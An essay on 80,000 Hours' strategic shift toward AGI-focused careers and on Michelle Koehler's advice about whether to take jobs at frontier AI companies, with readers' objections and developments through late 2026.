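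Koehler shared several of his worries but thought he had misdescribed the shift. She argued that nobody can aim directly at "the good", so an organisation has to pursue something more concrete and hope that it leads there. 80,000 Hours used to pursue career changes across several causes and now pursues careers that help AGI go well. Both are proxies for the good, and staff choose between them by asking the same question as before.

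This is true but incomplete, because the two proxies carry different risks. Under the old one, someone who moved into global health counted as a success, so some of the organisation's work would have been valuable even if it was wrong about AI. Most of that protection is lost under the new one, so staff have more reason to keep checking their judgement about AI.

Koehler gave examples to show that the commitment to EA's ideas was real. The web programme's three aims for readers cover thinking in terms of impact, career position and awareness of AI, and she was considering a fourth, making them more tactically sophisticated about AI. Pursuing all of these complicates the site and will put some people off, but she thought it was worthwhile because readers might otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helps. She also said Bowerman had recently spent several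 weeks on priorities within AI, comparing misalignment with AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds. They argued about whether humanity has to settle the rights of AI systems before those systems become very powerful, because bad early policies might be hard to undo.

Judging by these examples, the analysis continues but now concerns which AI problem to work on. Reardon was also worried about comparisons between AI and everything else, and 80,000 Hours had said it would do little work on other causes. A commenter who replied to Koehler described the difficulty well, saying that an organisation can lead with a process, which is EA, or with a conclusion, which is making AGI go well. 80,000 Hours had been the model of the first, and the commenter doubted that even Koehler could do both. In another discussion, Koehler granted that short timelines leave less time for open-ended debate,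 and that it's reasonable to be sad about this. She added that EA had always been about doing good as well as thinking about it.

### From the memo to the shift

In 2023 Koehler defended general EA and wanted only a modest reallocation, but she also wrote that shorter timelines, if justified, would be a strong reason to invest more in AI specifically. This is the main argument of the 2025 announcement, and it explains most of the apparent reversal in her support for the new strategy.

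Her other condition, justified confidence that one problem matters far more than the rest, is harder to meet. As zdgroff pointed out, evidence that AGI is coming sooner doesn't show that it is more dangerous. Koehler herself told zdgroff that AI risk was not certainly or obviously the most pressing issue. By the standard of her memo, that is too little confidence to stop caring about what EA itself provides.

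But she didn't recommend that the whole community follow. She hoped people in EA would keep working on a variety of problems, and one organisation can change almost completely while the community as a whole changes modestly. This defence depends on others taking over the general work, and it is weaker for 80,000 Hours than for most organisations because so many people first come to EA through it.

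In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argued that her web team should continue to teach EA's ideas and encourage readers to join the community. She wrote this as a personal view, though it helps shape the team's strategy. In the 2023 memo, the value of general EA had depended largely on doubt about which cause was best, but she now thought EA was useful even to someone who had settled on AI.

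*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill 2025) noted that Koehler's memo made many of the same points. MacAskill thought EA should make the transition to a world with AGI a major part of its mission, but that this should include neglected subjects such as AI welfare, AI persuasion and space governance. Technical AI safety now has its own fellowships and high salaries, while almost no new people are entering these other subjects. He thought they especially need people who will change their minds quickly. If he is right, the habits Koehler defended in 2023 are most useful in the parts of AI work that aren't yet established fields.

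## Advice on AI careers and on jobs at frontier AI companies

The 2025 strategy points readers towards a fairly small set of careers. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours listed governance and policy, technical safety research, fieldbuilding, security and hardware among its AI-focused paths. Several of these can lead to frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) discusses whether to work at one, and lists the jobs there that its career reviews highlight:

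- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them)
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing company policies for releasing new systems safely
- information security, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft

80,000 Hours also suggests safety work outside frontier AI companies, at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits that test models (such as METR and Apollo Research), and university groups. It notes that governments have trouble recruiting because they can't match company pay.

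Koehler ran the website, but she didn't write all of this advice. 80,000 Hours' archive of her work lists the article on jobs at frontier AI companies as first published in June 2023, which is misleading because her colleague Benjamin Hilton wrote that version. Koehler's rewrite replaced it in August 2024.

### From the 2020 list to the rewrite

Koehler (2020) had recommended some company jobs before Hilton did, in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours’ priority paths*, an EA Forum post from 26 June 2020. It accompanied that year's post on neglected problems, and Koehler put a version on the website in August as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*. Her suggestions ranged from history to specializing in Russia or India, and included formal verification, which uses software to prove that a program has certain properties. A commenter, Rohin, objected that formal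 verification mostly catches mistakes in carrying out a design, while the danger from AI lies in the design itself. Koehler found this somewhat persuasive but said she wasn't in a good position to judge, and passed it on to 80,000 Hours' AI specialists.

The list also included non-technical roles at leading AI companies. Koehler thought jobs in strategy, ethics or communications seemed promising, because people in them might recruit safety-minded researchers or make the company's culture more careful. Someone could also help a safety team directly by running its operations. But she warned that some of these jobs might have only "a veneer of contributing to AI safety".

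In his 2023 review, Hilton called the choice "complicated" and drew on two surveys of experts. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, though he wasn't confident enough to recommend one over another. He judged that speeding up AI in general was probably harmful, but that many jobs that did so, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. He also counted the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage.

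*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024), the EA Forum copy of the rewrite, says staff decided to update the article in May 2024. Events of the previous year had made them more worried about these companies, and they wanted to explain why they still thought some people should work there. Most of the events described in the rewrite involve OpenAI. In autumn 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. After employees threatened to leave, he returned and then replaced the board. In spring 2024, several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly in part because their team hadn't received the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI had also financially pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

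Koehler kept the verdict "it's complicated" but made the advice more cautious. Where Hilton had written that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk, she wrote "some". She wrote that influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. She now advised most readers to avoid certain jobs, including communications, which she had called promising in 2020.

### Four questions about a job

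Koehler's advice amounts to four questions, and the first is **what the job mainly does**. She thinks most jobs at frontier AI companies cause acceleration, meaning they bring transformative AI closer and leave less time to make it safe. Researchers do this directly, and salespeople do it indirectly by bringing in money. Her rule of thumb is not to take a job if acceleration is one of its primary effects.

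Koehler allows exceptions for some work that could speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the field. Koehler guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. She adds that slowing down now could make progress more abrupt later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. An unusually responsible company might also make the world safer by staying ahead of careless ones. That last exception is the easiest to abuse, since most people who join a company already think well of it.

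In the comments, Yonatan Cale advised applicants to check the specific project, because a "safety" team may do work that mainly makes models more capable. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all useful safety work makes models more capable to some extent, and that people should ask how much it advances capabilities relative to safety. Cale suggested keeping safety results private. Nanda thought this wouldn't work because the results only matter if the companies use them.

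**How the company behaves** matters most for general jobs, whose value depends on the company's overall direction. Koehler guesses that keeping powerful models secure is good whoever owns them. She tells applicants to discount what employees say, since companies select people who believe in their decisions, and to look for evidence in costly actions such as big expenditures and corporate deals. She also recommends AI Lab Watch, a site that scored companies on their safety practices, but warns that commercial pressure pushes all of them towards similar behaviour.

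**The ability to resist pressure** depends partly on character. Koehler looks for people who understand the risks well, question their own work and are less sensitive than average to incentives. Someone who joins a company because they think it is too relaxed about risk may become relaxed too, without hearing a good argument for it. She recommends keeping friends outside the company and staying in touch with other people who work on safety.

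Finally, she asks **whether the person is ready to leave**. High pay and shares that employees receive only if they stay make leaving harder, so she advises keeping enough savings to quit. Koehler had earlier covered related subjects in 2023, in an August post about a "pivot pledge" and a talk called "Flexibility and dedication" at an EA conference in Boston.

Readers who had challenged employers elsewhere said that acting on principle is harder than it sounds. At 23, yanni kyriacos reported a bullying manager, and the company fired the manager after an investigation. kyriacos still called reporting her the hardest thing they had ever done, and quit immediately afterwards. huw represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and then faced intimidating meetings over trivial comments.

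### One applicant, two offers

Suppose an engineer has two job offers from the same company. One job is to test whether the company's models deceive users. The other pays 40% more and involves building a product to sell to banks.

The testing job passes the first question if the company uses the results to fix or hold back models. The product job mainly raises revenue. Koehler thinks building applications accelerates AI less than training bigger models does, but she still advises against product jobs unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. The second question therefore matters more for the product job. If the company has broken safety promises, the engineer should turn down the product job, but the testing job may still be worth doing.

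The last two questions could rule out both offers. If the engineer tends to adopt colleagues' opinions and has a mortgage that only this salary can cover, similar testing work at METR or the UK AI Security Institute might be a better choice. If neither is a problem, the testing job looks good. The engineer should still check that it won't turn into a different role, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering safety applicants towards other work.

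Koehler doesn't say how to weigh the answers, so an engineer who is excellent at testing but bad at resisting pressure has to judge whether the good work is worth the risk that the job will change them.

### Whether one more researcher matters

Koehler thinks replaceability, the idea that somebody else will build the bank product anyway, is a weak argument for the engineer to rely on. The company probably made the offer because it expects the engineer to do better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is short of talent. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. She adds that common-sense morality also counts against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen either way.

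The reply shows that the harm isn't zero, but replaceability can still reduce it. If the engineer would do ten units of work and the runner-up nine, accepting the job adds one unit, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. The same is true of safety jobs, so an applicant who discounts the harm of a job because of replaceability should also discount the good of a safety job.

In the comments, JackM argued that a safety-conscious person might be better than whoever would otherwise be hired, even in a job that speeds up AI development, because they would cooperate with safety teams and raise concerns. Koehler's argument that individual employees usually can't change much is a partial answer. But JackM is right that how someone does the work matters as well as how fast they do it.

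A footnote gives a more careful version of the argument, taken from 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. For that piece, staff asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities, and published 11 answers. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. The respondent argued that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while learning a great deal that could later help safety.

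For a rough estimate, assume that transformative AI is ten years away and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. One more researcher among 6,000, working for the whole period, would bring it about 15 hours closer. But 6,000 is probably too high, because most people at a general conference don't work on the most powerful models. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the number who advance the frontier in dangerous ways at hundreds or perhaps low thousands. Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI. With 1,000 researchers, one more would bring transformative AI more than three and a half days closer.

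The argument is weaker still as advice to a large audience. If 100 readers followed it, they would bring transformative AI about two months closer in a field of 6,000 researchers, and about eleven months closer in a field of 1,000. These figures may be too high, because doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the speed of progress. But the respondent said the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as major companies and funders, and a website with millions of visits a year is closer to a big actor than to a single applicant.

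The small fraction also supports the argument less than it seems to. If 600 people worked in safety research, the engineer would add ten times as large a share there as in a field of 6,000, so the case for taking the harmful job first depends on learning something that the engineer couldn't learn elsewhere. Koehler is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and she recommends trying hard to find another way to build skills. She wouldn't rule it out completely, since many worthwhile plans involve some risk of harm.

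### Objections to the advice

Mowshowitz made the best-known objection before the rewrite, in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thought it reasonable to do safety work at a company after checking that the work was real. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to build frontier models to gain influence or career capital (skills, connections, credentials and character that make later work more effective). He said people can learn about AI at companies that aren't pushing the frontier. He also said that years at a powerful company change a person, and he thought even well-meaning people shouldn't trust themselves to stay the same.

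Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that the experts 80,000 Hours consults are unusually divided. He said that some whose advice he normally finds sound think it would be insane not to take almost any job at a leading company. He also suggested that slowing one company might make little difference if the others continue. Mowshowitz accepted that some arguments for going faster were legitimate, but he thought some supporters of going faster contradicted themselves by claiming both that safety research was already going well and that it couldn't progress without more capable models.

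Koehler's rewrite is closer to Mowshowitz's view than Hilton's review was, because it makes avoiding acceleration the default. But Koehler considers these companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety, while Mowshowitz doubts that career capital is a very useful idea.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post, opposes even safety jobs at these companies. It argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher won't change this, and that a contract may stop that researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere. Koehler would answer that some jobs reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. Information security is her best example, because keeping a dangerous model from thieves helps even if nobody knows how to align it.

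Other readers thought the article made it too easy to rationalise joining. Pivocajs worried that people would take the summary to mean that anyone smart and moral could safely join, when most people probably give in to bad incentives. Pivocajs suggested saying "err on the side of not joining", or that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend these jobs to 95% of the people who could get them. Koehler didn't reply in that thread. The criticism is fair, because applicants who overrate their independence are likely to pass a self-assessment. leillustrations proposed a more practical check, donating at least the difference between the company salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. Finding that unacceptable suggests that an applicant is motivated partly by the salary.

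80,000 Hours also discloses a tie to Anthropic in a footnote. Koehler's article links to advice for AI companies by Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Elsewhere in the article, Koehler reports that AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the highest safety score. 80,000 Hours didn't produce that score, and there is no evidence that the tie affected its advice, but disclosing the tie beside the score would be more useful.

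Staff moves between funders and AI companies add to the concern. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. 80,000 Hours has since added his post to the article's reading list. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement as a whole has grown too close to AI companies.

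### The job board and OpenAI

In summer 2024 a forum member called Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Raemon cited the agreements not to criticise the company, the broken promise of computing power and the departures of safety staff. Raemon thought some people might still do good there, but only with unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a public job board would send people who had neither. Raemon didn't object to 80,000 Hours keeping an article about the decision, though the existing one needed updating.

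The job board's manager replied, rather than Koehler. The manager had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, but said that listing a job isn't an endorsement of the employer. Staff had already limited the OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. The manager argued that preventing the theft of OpenAI's models would be good for the world even if the company were reckless.

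Raemon then asked how staff would recognise a job that was safety work in name only. The manager said it would be a warning sign if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goals shifted away from safety. These tests are reasonable, but someone who took the job in the first month could work there for nearly a year before the lack of research counted as a warning sign.

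Another commenter doubted that the listings helped at all, arguing that OpenAI is so well known that someone who needs a job board to discover it probably isn't right for a difficult safety role, and that a listing from 80,000 Hours may look like approval even with warnings attached. The manager revised the warnings, which Raemon called an improvement. The manager's defence is most convincing for security roles, where a qualified person might not have thought of applying to an AI company.

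### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours has made only small changes to the article since August 2024. It has updated the names of the government institutes and added some reading and a point about OpenAI's legal struggle to end its nonprofit's direct control of the company. The article still describes the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and puts powerful general AI "potentially in the next few decades", although elsewhere the organisation now expects AGI within the next decade. Shorter timelines weaken the case for taking a harmful job to build skills, because they leave less time to use those skills.

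The claim that most company jobs mainly help the business still looks plausible. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that openings for people who bring products to market had increased quickly. Job advertisements show what a new applicant is likely to find, though not what existing staff do.

Koehler's ranking of technical work has held up less well. She wrote that making models larger, with more computing power and data, probably contributed most to acceleration, though better algorithms might also play a substantial role. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer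 than 10^26 operations in training, and some of those advanced the frontier.

An applicant who chose a job improving algorithms over one training larger models might therefore cause more acceleration. Koehler's list of jobs to avoid already includes work on improving model design and training methods, so the practical advice is sounder than the explanation. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so work on scale isn't harmless either.

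Her advice to look for evidence of costly sacrifices by a company is more useful now than in 2024, because there is more such evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Both decisions could lose it money and customers. But smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic planned to start training in January, so a job there could still accelerate AI development.

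Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped a release, the one planned in October for GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Dropping the release is better evidence of a commitment to safety than a promise, and it came from the company that Koehler's article criticises most. An applicant today should weigh it against the broken promises of 2024, and ask whether the people who ran the tests had the power to stop the release.
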